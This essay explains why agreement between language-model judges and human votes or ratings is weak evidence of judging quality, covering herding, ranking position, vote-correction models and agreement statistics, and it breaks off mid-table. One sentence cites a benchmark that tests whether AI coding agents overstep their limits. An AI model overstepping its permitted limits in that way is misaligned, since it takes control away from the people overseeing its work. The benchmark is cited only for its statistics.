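# Agreement between language model judgements and human votes as a measure of judgement quality

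## What is compared, and what agreement is meant to show

In a project with Matt Brooks, Alejandro Botas had a language model score about a quarter of the posts published on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2024, giving each a mark from 1 to 10 for the quality of its reasoning and evidence. He then compared the scores with each post's karma, the total from readers' votes for and against it.

A model judge is a language model that scores, ranks or compares items such as posts, answers, essays or arguments. Much of the research literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers and researchers use model judges because human judging is slow and expensive. To test a model judge, they usually compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same items, which serve as the human reference. How closely the two match does not by itself show how well the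 model judges. When they disagree, the model may have judged badly, the votes may have rewarded something other than quality, or the model and the people may have answered different questions.

### Votes and ratings

Votes come from readers who choose what to read and whether to vote. Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities by topic, lets readers vote each comment up or down, and a comment's score is the upvotes minus the downvotes. Karma on the Effective Altruism Forum is based on the same idea. Voters don't have to give a reason or apply a common standard, and the score doesn't count readers who don't vote. An advantage of votes is that they already exist, often in very large numbers.

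Researchers collect ratings by assigning people to judge each item, usually on a stated scale. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a panel of three annotators rated each of 1,994 machine-written answers against a reference answer. An answer scored 1 if it fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed to or contained a factual conflict. Before starting the real work, the annotators studied worked examples and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks.

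Researchers who collect several ratings of an item commonly merge them into a single "gold label" and measure the model judge by its agreement with that label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object to this practice in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. For a property such as toxicity or helpfulness, the same rater may find two ratings reasonable, depending on how they read the instructions. If the form accepts only one answer, the gold label does not show that the rater found both reasonable.

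### Reliability, validity and correlation

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies the social science distinction between reliability and validity to model judges. Random errors, which make repeated measurements inconsistent, reduce reliability, while systematic errors reduce validity. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable, because it gives the same person the same reading each time, but it is not a valid measure of weight. A scale whose readings vary randomly around the true weight is unreliable but has no systematic error.

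A measure can also be invalid because it measures the wrong thing, which recalibration cannot fix. A tape measure gives consistent readings of height, and tall people tend to weigh more, but it does not measure weight. *LLJ Cards* (2026) ties a model judge's validity to whether its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in terms of the concept they are supposed to assess. Someone therefore has to define "quality" before anyone can determine whether a judge's scores are a valid measure of it.

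*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven model judges on pairs of texts that differed by a small edit. A good judge should have kept its verdict when the edit altered only the style, and changed it when the edit altered the property being judged. When set to a comparable level of steadiness, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts after style edits but 0.319 for responding to edits that altered the judged property, so they would have passed a test of consistency alone.

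The usual way to compare a model's scores with karma is to calculate their correlation. In *Who's Counting*, Paulos (2010) gives the example of people's heights and weights, which are positively correlated because when one goes up, the other tends to go up as well. There are exceptions, such as short heavy people, and the size of the correlation reflects how many exceptions there are and how large they are. The most common version runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the points on a graph of the two quantities lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line tendency either way.

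A constant error does not affect a correlation. A scale that reads two kilos too heavy still correlates perfectly with true weight, because the differences between people stay the same. Han and colleagues make the same point about model judges: one that is always too harsh can still correlate perfectly with a human panel. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to rank posts, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to reject every answer below a pass mark. Where the model and the people choose among the same few verdicts, such as "first answer better", "second answer better" and "tie", researchers can instead count how often the verdicts match. This gives the raw agreement, which they often correct for matches that would occur by chance.

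### Judging quality and predicting votes

A model gives a quality judgement when asked how good a post is, and a vote prediction when asked how readers received it. Brooks and Botas kept the two separate. Their pipeline produced quality scores and a "Predicted Karma" score, for which the model could also use the karma of related earlier posts. The two are easy to confuse because researchers can compare either with the same votes.

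A model that is good at one task may not be good at the other. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested vote prediction on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. They took comments from the top 5% of each community's scores and an equal number from the bottom 70%, then asked several OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) which comments belonged to the top group. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a system ranks a random comment from the top group above a random comment from the bottom group, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.53 and 0.62, depending on the prompt and how much context they saw. A simple statistical classifier trained on the votes scored 0.65, and the best trained system scored 0.74.

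With plain prompts, the models missed more than 80% of the comments that the communities had valued. Goyal and colleagues think this happened because the models applied general standards of quality and so passed over in-jokes, casual humour and direct personal experience. If that is right, the result shows that the models lacked information about what each community likes, and it is little evidence of whether they can recognise a well-argued comment. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may predict votes better.

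Forecasting tournaments provide a reverse case, with the advantage over forum posts that later events show who was right. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of world events and the forecasters' written reasons. Human ratings of those reasons correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the individual forecasts. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), though length had almost no relation to accuracy. A program that only counted words would therefore have predicted the ratings fairly well.

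In the same sample, a score that Karvetski and colleagues built from a language model's readings of the explanations correlated at 0.23 with accuracy. They had fitted the score to accuracy, so this result does not show how well the model's judgements would do unaided. In a second, independent dataset, human ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts about as well as the score did. Accuracy is also only part of what makes an explanation good. Still, using the tournament ratings as the reference would have given a model judge a better result for taking length into account.

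### How agreement with people became the standard test

Researchers have long relied on human annotators to assess machine-generated text. When language models began to take over this work, the natural check was whether their scores correlated with the annotators'. Chehbouni and colleagues identify this as a test of convergent validity, in which researchers gain confidence in a new measure if it correlates with an established measure of the same thing.

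*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, used two sets of human verdicts. The first came from MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, said which of two answers was better or declared a tie. Because these people were asked to judge and were paid for it ($20 for 20 questions), their verdicts are ratings, although the paper calls them votes. The second set came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put their own question to two anonymous chatbots and voted for the answer they preferred. These verdicts are closer to votes on a forum, since visitors came by choice and were not paid.

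OpenAI's GPT-4 then judged the same pairs. Because model judges often favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers gave GPT-4 each pair in both orders. They counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. They defined agreement as the chance that two different judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| Human verdicts | Ties | GPT-4 with a person | Two people | Guessing |
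|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench, first question | left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| MT-bench, first question | counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| MT-bench, follow-up | left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| MT-bench, follow-up | counted | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Chatbot Arena | left out | 87% | no figure | 50% |
| Chatbot Arena | counted | 64% | no figure | 33% |

The top row shows the famous result that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Leaving out ties for this result removed about a third of the comparisons (859 of 1,343 remained for GPT-4 with a person), presumably the hard ones. Agreement also depended on which chatbots had written the answers. It was about 70% where the two were of similar strength and nearly 100% where one was far better, so a different selection of chatbots would have changed the headline figure.

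GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, against 81% between people, also doesn't show that it is a better judge than a person. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so their agreement is one third, but a model that picks A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that sides with the majority will therefore tend to score higher than the average pair of people, whether or not the majority is right.

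The study also contains a hint that disagreement need not count against the model. When a labeler's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the labeler GPT-4's written judgement. Labelers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed something they had missed, or the fluency of its explanation may have persuaded them, and the figures don't show which.

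Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong model judge is a practical way to approximate human preferences. This is a narrower claim than saying the judge recognises quality, but later work has often moved from the first claim to the second. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses the name "judgment validity" for a judge's accuracy, chance-corrected agreement and rank correlation, measured on datasets of human preferences. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (November 2026) compared a model judge of logical quality with human readers, using a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.21 between the judge and the readers and 0.10 among the readers. The judge therefore agreed with the readers more than they agreed with each other, which is the test GPT-4 passed in 2023. However, the readers barely agreed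 on what they were rating, so matching them is only weak evidence that the judge is good.

### The inference under test

Written out, the argument from agreement to quality has three lines:

1. People's votes track quality.
2. The model's scores agree with people's votes.
3. So the model's scores track quality.

Botas reasons in roughly this way about the forum posts, while calling karma a flawed stand-in for quality. Botas expects better graders' scores to correlate more strongly with karma, up to a limit set by the noise and quality of the human scores.

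The conclusion would follow if "track" and "agree" meant a perfect match, but it may not follow from correlations. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* shows that two positive correlations guarantee a positive third exactly when their squares add up to more than 1. If the two are equal, each has to exceed about 0.71. For example, if votes correlate with quality at 0.5 and the model correlates with votes at 0.5, the correlation between model and quality can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. If both figures were 0.8, it would be at least 0.28.

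*When is correlation transitive?* proves that, when nothing else is known about three quantities, the correlation between two of them will on average equal the product of the other two correlations. If a model's judgements correlate at 0.5 with human votes, and the votes correlate at 0.5 with quality, the expected correlation between the model's judgements and quality is 0.25, which is rather weak but better than the worst case. Usually something else is known, and it can change this estimate a lot. The model may track quality better than the product suggests if it and the voters both respond to sound argument, and worse if both respond to length or to a famous author.

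The first line of the argument fails if readers vote for something other than quality, or if the posts they see differ from those they miss. The second can fail because the measure of agreement is unsuitable, the sample contains too many easy cases, or the votes are too few and noisy to show a real match. Even if both lines are true, the conclusion fails if the model matches a part of the votes that doesn't reflect quality.

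People also take low agreement as evidence that the model is a poor judge. This inference requires its own assumptions: that the votes reflect quality closely enough for a good judge to match them, that they are consistent enough for a match to be detectable, and that the model and the voters were answering the same question.

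## What upvotes record besides quality

A post's score depends on how many people see it, how many of them read it, how many readers vote, and which way they vote. Suppose 1,000 people see the title of post A, 300 read it, and 30 vote, 24 up and 6 down, for a score of 18. Only 200 people see post B, but 100 read it and 20 vote, 18 up and 2 down, for a score of 16. Post A ranks higher, although 18% of B's readers upvoted it, compared with 8% of A's. A model judge that reads the two texts has no information about how many people saw each post, so it may reasonably prefer B and still count as wrong.

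### Who sees a post

Sites that rank items by votes give some of them far more readers than others. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, studied Reddit and Hacker News, a similar site for programming and technology news. Within a Reddit community, posts appeared in order of this quantity:

log(upvotes − downvotes) − (age in minutes ÷ 750)

The ranking formula takes the logarithm of a post's votes, so going from 10 votes to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000, and early votes strongly affect how many people see the post later. The formula also subtracts the post's age, which pushes every post down over time. After 12 hours, more than 95% of articles had collected over 90% of the votes they would ever get. More people visit these sites on a Monday morning than on a Saturday night, so a score also depends on when the author published.

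Stoddard measured the effect of display position by comparing Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. These articles had done equally well so far, and where they entered the ranking depended on which other articles were in it at the time. The median final score was 35 for articles that started on the first page, 5 for those on the second and 4 for those on the third. Only about 1,500 of the roughly 5,000 articles submitted during the study reached the main ranking. A score near zero may therefore mean that readers disliked an article or that hardly anyone saw it.

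An author's name can also win votes. Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023), in *Identity effects in social media*, ran an 89-week experiment on a site similar to Reddit, with nearly 350,000 comments, that randomly determined whether viewers saw the commenter's name. Well-known commenters may get more votes because they write better comments, and hiding their names shows how much of their advantage remains when readers can judge only the comment. According to Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media, Taylor et al. (2023)*, names accounted for 28% to 61% of the variation in votes associated with commenters' output, reputation and reciprocity. For this reason alone, a model judge that doesn't see names should disagree with votes to some extent, while one that does could agree more closely by favouring well-known commenters.

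The Effective Altruism Forum's audience has grown, so older posts tend to have less karma than newer ones of the same quality. *Karma Police*, a post on the forum, describes a version of the ranking that adjusts for this "inflation". Readers can also cast a strong upvote, which counts for more than an ordinary one, so the same total can come from many mildly pleased readers or a few enthusiastic ones. The forum also ranks posts with a "community" tag lower than their karma would otherwise place them, so presumably fewer people read and vote on them.

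### What a vote expresses

People may upvote a post because it is well argued, because they agree with it, because it made them laugh, to thank the author, or to support a friend. The total adds all these votes together.

Some of the clearest evidence on agreement comes from Amazon reviews, which customers can mark as helpful. *Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) cites a study of reviews that had essentially the same text but gave the product different star ratings. Customers considered a review more helpful when its star rating was closer to the consensus, which the quality of the writing can't explain. The paper also cites evidence that people vote strategically, to correct a ranking they think is wrong. Someone who finds a review decent but overrated may vote against it, but might have voted for it if its score had been lower.

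In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 Reddit communities, each with the comment it replied to, and asked for up to three keywords to explain each one's success. "Relatable" applied to 7,752 comments and "humor" to 6,785. In 135 cases the model answered that the comment should not have been highly upvoted, most often because it contained offensive language or a personal attack. Two people checked a sample of 160 comments and found that 77% of the qualities the model had named were present.

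These figures describe popular comments, so they are weaker evidence about why people voted for them. The researchers didn't run the same analysis on unpopular comments, which may contain just as many jokes, and they didn't ask the voters. Still, it is hard to argue that Reddit votes mainly reward careful reasoning. *VASTU* also found that communities differ in what they value.

Style also has a measurable effect on scores among posts by comparable authors. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) drew on 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities. It compared posts in the top quarter of a community's scores with posts from the bottom half on the same day, adjusting for the author's earlier scores, activity and account age. An increase of one standard deviation in readability went with 40% higher odds of a high score. Posts that invited broad discussion also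 did better than narrow requests for help. Even after these adjustments, newcomers had about 6% lower odds of a high score than established users.

Readability is part of good writing, so votes and quality may well agree on it. But posts with more hedging words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", had about 3% lower odds of a high score per standard deviation. An honest argument about an uncertain question needs such words, and a model judge that gives credit for them would agree slightly less with the votes. The study was observational, so unmeasured factors could explain part of these differences. The researchers treat a high score as a sign of approval and don't assume that the post is accurate or good.

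### Experiments on herding

Readers can usually see how others have voted before they vote. If a high score makes them more likely to upvote a post, an early lead can grow regardless of the post's quality, an effect known as herding. Herding is hard to detect in ordinary data because a post with many early upvotes may simply be good. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning early votes at random.

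Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, added artificial votes to comments on an unnamed news site. According to MIT News, the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. An artificial upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no matching effect, because other users tended to correct it. Herding also varied by topic and by whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies, which suggests that votes partly reflect loyalty.

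*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports similar experiments on Reddit in which downvotes did have lasting effects.

| Random early vote | Comments on the unnamed site | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote | 25% higher final rating | 11% higher | no positive herding |
| Downvote | other users corrected it | 5% lower | 37% lower |

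Most of these effects are modest compared with the usual differences between posts. Hacker News posts that started on the first page had a median score seven times as high as those that started on the second, so a shift of 11% would leave many comparisons unchanged. But effects can be larger than average among top-scoring posts. On Reddit, an artificial upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Votes given at random mostly add noise, because they help good and bad posts alike. Real early votes, however, may come from the poster's friends or followers, and herding then amplifies their preferences.

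Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied what happens when many such influences build up. They created a website where 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. One group saw no information about other people's choices. The researchers split everyone else at random among eight separate "worlds", in which people saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads, so all eight worlds had the same starting point.

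The researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that chose independently. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in that group. A song's success also varied widely between worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads than when it showed them in random order with the counts beside them. Songs that did very well in the independent group rarely failed elsewhere, and those that did very badly rarely became hits, but most of the others could reach almost any level of popularity.

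In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed people download counts that made the least popular songs look the most popular, and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Even a perfect judge of the songs could not have predicted any one world's ranking very closely, since the other seven ranked the same songs differently. Stoddard cites a later analysis of the same data by Krumme and colleagues, who found that download counts affected which songs people played but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The experiments therefore don't show that people liked a song more because it was popular. If forum readers behave the same way, the share of readers who upvote a post is a better guide to what they thought of it than the total number of upvotes.

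Taste in pop songs is also more personal than the soundness of an argument, so forum readers might depend less on each other's choices than listeners do. *LW anchoring experiment*, a small study by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, tested whether an early comment could change the karma of posts on LessWrong, an essay forum with a voting system like that of the Effective Altruism Forum. After publishing a post, Gwern tossed a coin to decide whether to comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" from a second account, with a generic reason such as "very interesting" or "not enough math". The account did not vote on the post. Other authors agreed to do the same with their posts, and Gwern recorded the karma 30 days later.

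The eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative comment averaged 21. A single post with 120 karma accounts for much of the gap, and without it the positive group averages 33. A test that compares only the order of the scores gave a p-value of 0.11, meaning that if the comments made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in nine. Without the outlier, the p-value was 0.20. Gwern also fitted a model that gave a tiny p-value, but that result is unreliable because the model assumes much less scatter than these scores show.

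Gwern had planned to continue the experiment for a year but lost interest and stopped early. Every post had a planted comment, so the data can't show whether praise raised karma or criticism lowered it. Readers also downvoted the negative comments to an average of about −6, which suggests that many readers did not take the criticism seriously. The result is compatible with early comments having a large effect or no effect.

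### How closely popularity follows quality

Votes may still put posts in roughly the right order. To test this, Stoddard defined an article's quality as the score it would get if every article reached the same number of users and nobody could see earlier votes.

He estimated this from records of each article's votes and position, taken every ten minutes over about two weeks in 2014. The model works roughly as follows:

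expected votes in ten minutes = attention at that position × quality of the article × effect of its age × effect of its current score

Because articles move up and down the page, we can separate the effect of attention from that of quality. Suppose an article gets six votes in ten minutes at position 5 and two in ten minutes at position 20. Leaving age and score aside, position 5 gets three times as much attention as position 20. If another article gets four votes in ten minutes at position 20, its estimated quality is twice that of the first. For Reddit, Stoddard then adjusted the estimate for the balance of upvotes and downvotes.

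He checked the method on the music experiment. He fitted the model to the eight worlds where people could see download counts, then used it to predict each song's downloads in the group that chose independently. The predictions were too low by a constant factor but otherwise closely matched the real downloads.

Stoddard then calculated the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score, which measures how well the two orderings match. It was 0.80 on Hacker News, and in five Reddit communities it ranged from 0.54 for world news to 0.75 for "today I learned", where people share interesting facts. In the music experiment it was 0.57. Few mediocre articles became very popular, and few good ones got low scores. These correlations are high for sites where an article's starting position matters so much, and they are the best evidence here that popularity depends on more than luck.

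However, they apply only to articles that got a reasonable amount of attention, because the method needs several observations of each one. Stoddard also estimated quality from the same votes that make up the final score, so a lucky run of votes raises both, which probably makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it is. Most importantly, "quality" here means appeal to the site's users under fair conditions. A misleading headline that users would upvote wherever it appeared gets a high quality estimate in the model.

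Reddit users can also correct the site's mistakes by submitting an overlooked link again. Of the videos that had over a million views on YouTube and became popular on Reddit, only 59% did so on the first submission. People usually post a forum essay only once, so one that readers overlook may never get another chance. Stoddard studied links to outside articles and excluded discussion posts, so his correlations may not hold for forum essays.

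### Karma and the Decade Review

In the Effective Altruism Forum's Decade Review, users gave old posts between −9 and +9 points according to how valuable they had been, sometimes with years of hindsight. *Karma Police* compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by inflation-adjusted karma and found a correlation of 0.47.

The calculation used the top 150 posts in the Review and the top 371 by karma. Over half of the Review posts were missing from the karma list, and the user gave each of these a karma rank of 1,000, though their real ranks could have been anything from 372 downwards. The correlation therefore mostly reflects whether posts near the top of the Review were more likely to appear on the karma list, and assigning a rank other than 1,000 would have changed it. The sample also leaves out every post that did poorly in the Review, so the correlation across the whole forum may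 be far from 0.47.

The result still suggests that karma, which readers give soon after publication, is somewhat related to what they value later. A commenter on *Karma Police* reported similar correlations between karma and another forum user's estimates of posts' impact. But the Review was also a vote by members of the same community, who may have remembered a post because it was popular or because they knew the author. Both rankings would then share the same biases. *Karma Police* suggests that posts most members can understand and check may get more votes than specialised criticism that few can verify. Hindsight would not remove this bias, because most members would still not be specialists.

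### Correcting votes for position and herding

Researchers have tried to remove some of these influences by reconstructing the order in which people voted. Lee and colleagues called their model the Chinese Voting Process, after the Chinese Restaurant Process, a standard model in which newcomers tend to join the tables with the most people. They applied it to reviews of 363 Amazon products and to answers on 82 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums.

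In the model, a user first picks an answer to read, usually one near the top of the page, and then votes for or against it. The chance of an upvote depends on the answer's hidden quality, the shares of upvotes and downvotes it already has, and its length compared with the other answers. The researchers estimate the hidden quality as the value that best explains the whole sequence of votes.

For example, suppose one answer gets three upvotes and then three downvotes, and another gets the same votes in the reverse order. Both score zero. The model treats a vote against the majority as stronger evidence than a vote with it, because the voter had to resist the existing opinion, so it rates the second answer more highly. This is sensible if people tend to follow the majority, but it could mislead if the late upvotes came from the author's friends.

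Lee and colleagues tested how well the model predicted users' next votes. It did better than simpler versions, but leaving out the part that represents quality raised the average prediction error only from 0.095 to 0.098, so good predictions are weak evidence that the quality estimates are right. They also compared the estimates with the comments people had written under each answer. Answers with higher estimated quality tended to have more positive comments, and the points lay, on average, less than half as far from the trend line as they did for the site's own ranking.

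Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, point out that the older model doesn't take an answer's position into account when it predicts whether a vote will be positive. Their own method includes it:

chance of an upvote = S(quality + effect of earlier votes + effect of length + effect of position)

The function S turns any number into a probability. After fitting the model, the researchers calculate how people would have voted on the same answer at other positions and with other voting histories, and average the results. In one of their examples, two answers each get three upvotes, one always in first place and the other always in second. The method gives the second-place answer a slightly higher quality score (0.486 against 0.466) because votes are harder to get further down the page.

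In simulations, the method recovered the true order of the answers better than raw votes did. But the simulated users voted according to the researchers' own model, so this shows only that the method works if the model is correct. Nobody knows the true quality of real answers, so Liu and colleagues used two substitutes, how positive the comments were and GPT-4o's rating of how helpful the answer was. On each measure, the method beat both raw votes and the Chinese Voting Process in about three quarters of 120 communities.

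The corrected ranking still matched the comments only weakly. For a politics forum, the researchers measured agreement with the comments using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Raw votes scored 0.03 and the corrected ranking scored 0.17. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.17 means that the corrected ranking and the comments put about 59% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. Either the comments are a poor measure of quality or the correction leaves most of the problem in place.

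The use of GPT-4o also creates a problem for testing model judges. If we trust the corrected votes because they agree with one language model, another model's agreement with them proves little. The comments are not an independent check either, because GPT-4o rated how positive they were in the same prompt in which it rated the answer, with instructions to take the comments into account.

Neither method can remove a preference that most readers share. If most of them like jokes or conclusions they already hold, they will upvote answers containing these whatever the answer's position or voting history, and the models' quality estimates will include that preference. The corrections also don't account for the author's fame. Liu and colleagues assume that length is the only feature of an answer that affects both how the site treats it and how people vote, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.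 They also have no data on people who read an answer and didn't vote. Both methods need the order of the votes, so a researcher with only the final totals can't use either.

### When votes are a better or worse reference

Votes are the right reference for vote prediction, whatever people's reasons for voting, but they are more useful for assessing quality judgements when the posts had similar chances of attracting votes. Comparing posts from the same community and the same few months helps, as does leaving out posts that hardly anyone saw. Where a site publishes the number of readers, a researcher can divide the votes by it, as in the example of posts A and B. Dividing by readers is only a partial remedy, because a famous author or a striking title also changes what kind of people read a post.

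Votes are good evidence of a quality only if voters can recognise it. Many programmers can test whether an answer about code works. Few readers of a long post on the cost-effectiveness of a health programme will check its calculations, so their votes are better evidence of whether the post was clear and interesting than of whether it was right. Votes are even weaker evidence of quality when people vote by allegiance, as they may in a dispute between two camps within a community.

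Large differences in votes are better evidence of quality than small ones. In the music experiment, the best and worst songs usually ended up in roughly the right place, but the order of those in the middle depended heavily on chance. If a model judge prefers a post with 20 karma to one with 25, the votes give little reason to think it is wrong. A preference for a post with 5 karma over one with 200 is worth checking by reading both posts, provided both had plenty of readers.

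## Choosing and computing a measure of agreement

The same verdicts can look good or bad depending on the statistic that summarises them. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared six model judges with human raters on material from legal search systems, scored from 1 to 4. Llama 2 70B came second on a measure of how well a judge ranks items, but last on a measure of how often its scores exactly match the human scores. The right measure depends on whether the judge gives labels, scores or rankings, and on what people will use them for.

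### Yes/no labels

Suppose a researcher labels each of 200 posts "good" if its karma passes some cut-off and "poor" otherwise, then asks a model judge to label the same posts.

| | Model: good | Model: poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes: good | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Votes: poor | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The labels match on 160 posts:

raw agreement = (145 + 15) ÷ 200 = 0.80

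The share of posts on which the judge matches the votes is easy to understand, but it's misleading when most posts have the same label. A judge that called every post "good" without reading any of them would match the votes on 160 of the 200 posts and also score 0.80.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often the labels would match by chance. According to the votes, 80% of the posts are good, and the model labels 85% good. If the model had assigned its labels at random, both labels would be "good" for 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of the posts and "poor" for 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03.

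expected agreement = 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71

kappa = (raw agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) = (0.80 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. This judge's agreement is 31% of the way from chance to perfect. The judge that always answers "good" has an expected agreement of 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80, the same as its raw agreement, so its kappa is 0.

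Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows what kind of mistakes the model makes. The model rejected 15 posts that the votes labelled good and accepted 25 that they labelled poor. If we swapped those two counts, both measures would stay the same, but the model would be too strict instead of too lenient. A forum that wanted to filter out poor posts would want to know that the model caught only 15 of the 40 poor ones. Reporting the four counts lets readers work this out.

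Many papers report several coefficients side by side, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers on model judges and set out when the common measures coincide. With two labels, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number. For the 200 posts it is:

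phi = (145 × 15 − 15 × 25) ÷ √(160 × 40 × 170 × 30) = 0.315

Kappa is never further from zero than phi, and the two are equal only when the judge and the voters use "good" equally often. Here the rates are 85% and 80%, so kappa is only slightly lower, at 0.310. A large gap between kappa and phi would mean that the judge is much stricter or more lenient than the voters. It is therefore useful to report kappa with one of the five equivalent coefficients, but the other four add nothing. The five are no longer equivalent when there are three or more labels.

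### When one label dominates

Kappa usually falls when nearly all the items have the same label, even if the judge is just as good at recognising each kind. Take a judge that correctly labels 90% of good posts and 90% of poor ones. With 100 posts of each kind, raw agreement is 0.90, the agreement expected by chance is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. With 190 good posts and 10 poor ones, the judge gets 171 of the good and 9 of the poor right, so raw agreement is still 0.90. But expected agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.43. The judge makes 20 mistakes in both cases, but they lower kappa more in the second because agreement can exceed chance by at most 0.18, rather than 0.50.

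Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether AI coding agents overstep their limits, contains an example. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotations on a criterion about reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two criteria that were very rarely violated. The paper attributes the low values largely to this rarity. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, also found that kappa can swing widely, even below zero, when one rating accounts for most of the data. In such cases, a few verdicts on rare items can determine kappa.

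The fall in kappa is partly a quirk of the formula, but it also partly captures a real problem that raw agreement hides. In the collection with 10 poor posts, the judge labels 28 posts "poor", and 19 of those are good. A moderator who removed every post with that label would be wrong about two times in three, even though the judge labels 90% of posts correctly overall.

Some researchers switch to measures that stay higher when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and uses raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 to check its human annotators. For two labels, with q as the average share of "good" labels from the two judges:

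PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1

AC1 = (raw agreement − e) ÷ (1 − e), where e = 2q(1 − q)

PABAK and AC1 can both give a high score to a judge that has only learned which label is common. In the 200-post example, the model scores 0.60 on PABAK and 0.72 on AC1, well above its kappa of 0.31, but the judge that always answers "good" scores 0.60 and 0.76. Both measures are safer to use with human annotators when we know they have read the items.

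*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how chatbots answer users who show signs of psychosis, takes the opposite view. It uses kappa because most of the labels were expected to be negative and it considers kappa suitable for imbalanced labels. A judge indeed can't get a good kappa by repeating the common label, but kappas from collections with different shares of good items aren't comparable. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected measures, which helps readers tell whether a low chance-corrected score comes from an inconsistent judge or from imbalanced labels.

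For the same reason, fixed verbal labels for kappa are misleading. Landis and Koch's 1977 scale calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The psychosis study uses these labels, describing Gemini's kappa of 0.75 as substantial and Kimi's 0.56 as moderate. But the judge that is right about 90% of each kind of post drops from "substantial" to "moderate" when the mix of posts changes. The labels also don't account for how hard the task is.

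It is better to compare the model's kappa with the kappa between people on the same items. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled the items, which gives ten pairs of experts and so ten kappas to compare with the model's. The paper also gives a 95% interval for each judge's kappa by recalculating it on many random resamples of the items. Agreement between people also limits how well any judge can do, as the next section explains.

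### Scores

Suppose people give five posts the scores 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a model gives them 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The model ranks the posts in the same order as people do, but each of its scores is two points higher than theirs.

| Measure | Result |
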